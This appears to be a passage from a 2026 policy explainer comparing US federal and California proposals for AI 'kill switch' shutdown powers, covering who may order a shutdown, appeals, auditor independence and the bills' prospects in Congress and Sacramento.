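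Kennedy's approach avoids giving a federal official a new power to abuse. But it wouldn't help if a developer refused to stop a dangerous model, and it wouldn't prevent a developer from cutting off a hospital for commercial reasons. If Congress left export law unchanged, officials could also still use it.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis", and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. A revenue or computing threshold like those in the House bill would limit the mandate's reach by excluding most small medical tools, though not the large hosted models that some of those tools rely on.

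### California's new proposal

Two days later, Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea he had vetoed. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but didn't require any company to install a switch.

According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), Newsom's order called for considering whether to have an independent organisation continually check that the switch works, and whether to expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack". California could therefore avoid the gap in the federal bill if lawmakers write that definition carefully.

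The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main recommendations are to require companies to develop independently verified procedures for shutting down their models and to let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

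UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu Agency, reports that state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control before issuing an order. They would have to use the least restrictive measures that could remove the threat, and cancel the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

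These safeguards are much stronger than those in the federal bill. Officials could act before anyone was hurt, but they would need compelling evidence. The rule on least restrictive measures would also help the hospital, especially if a court counted harm to patients when judging how restrictive an order was.

It is less clear whether the state could act before the company had a chance to. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as meant for when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system, but the governor's summary doesn't mention refusal. Requiring a refusal would limit abuse and keep the decision with the engineers who know the system best. But it could waste time if the company didn't know its system was causing the harm, as happened at OpenAI. A bill could solve this by giving the company a short deadline and letting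 the state act at once if nobody there answered.

The rule for ending a shutdown order also needs more detail. An imminent danger can pass before anyone has repaired the fault, for example because an attacker has stopped for now. The state and the developer would then have to decide whether the model could restart with the fault still unrepaired.

CalMatters also reports that the state would license the auditors who test AI models, and could revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly auditor to certify its shutdown mechanism. But the state would then choose the people whose evidence might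 justify its own orders, so developers should be able to challenge an auditor's independence too.

### The proposals compared

The table uses the public descriptions of Kennedy's bill and the California recommendations, which aren't yet a bill.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | S.B. 1047 | California's 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders a shutdown | Homeland security secretary | The company | The developer | State officials |
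| Who carries it out | The company | The company | The developer | The developer |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | An uncontrollable system, judged by the company | The developer's judgement | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control |
| Appeal | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; court review if sought within 60 days | No government order to appeal | No appeal for users | Court review, with a possible temporary block |
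| Restoration | No rule | Left to the company | Left to the developer | Order ends when the imminent danger passes |
| Removal of an abuser | No rule | Left to the company | Left to the developer | Licences of unsuitable auditors only |
| Status | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | No binding force without legislation |

None of the four proposals has a procedure for suspending an official who abuses a shutdown power. Kennedy's bill and S.B. 1047 don't need one because they give the government no new shutdown power, but they leave the developer to police itself.

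### Chances of becoming law

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If that doesn't happen, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, and could then add a time limit and narrow the exclusion for testing.

A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let a different official, the commerce secretary, suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If Congress passed both bills without coordinating them, a developer could receive conflicting instructions from two departments.

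The FRONTIER Act could also limit what California can do. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown orders aren't on that list, but California's plan relies on incident reports to alert officials and on audits to show that the switch works. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but she hadn't published the revised text by 26 November.

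California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign one. If he does, his administration would be the first to hold the shutdown power.
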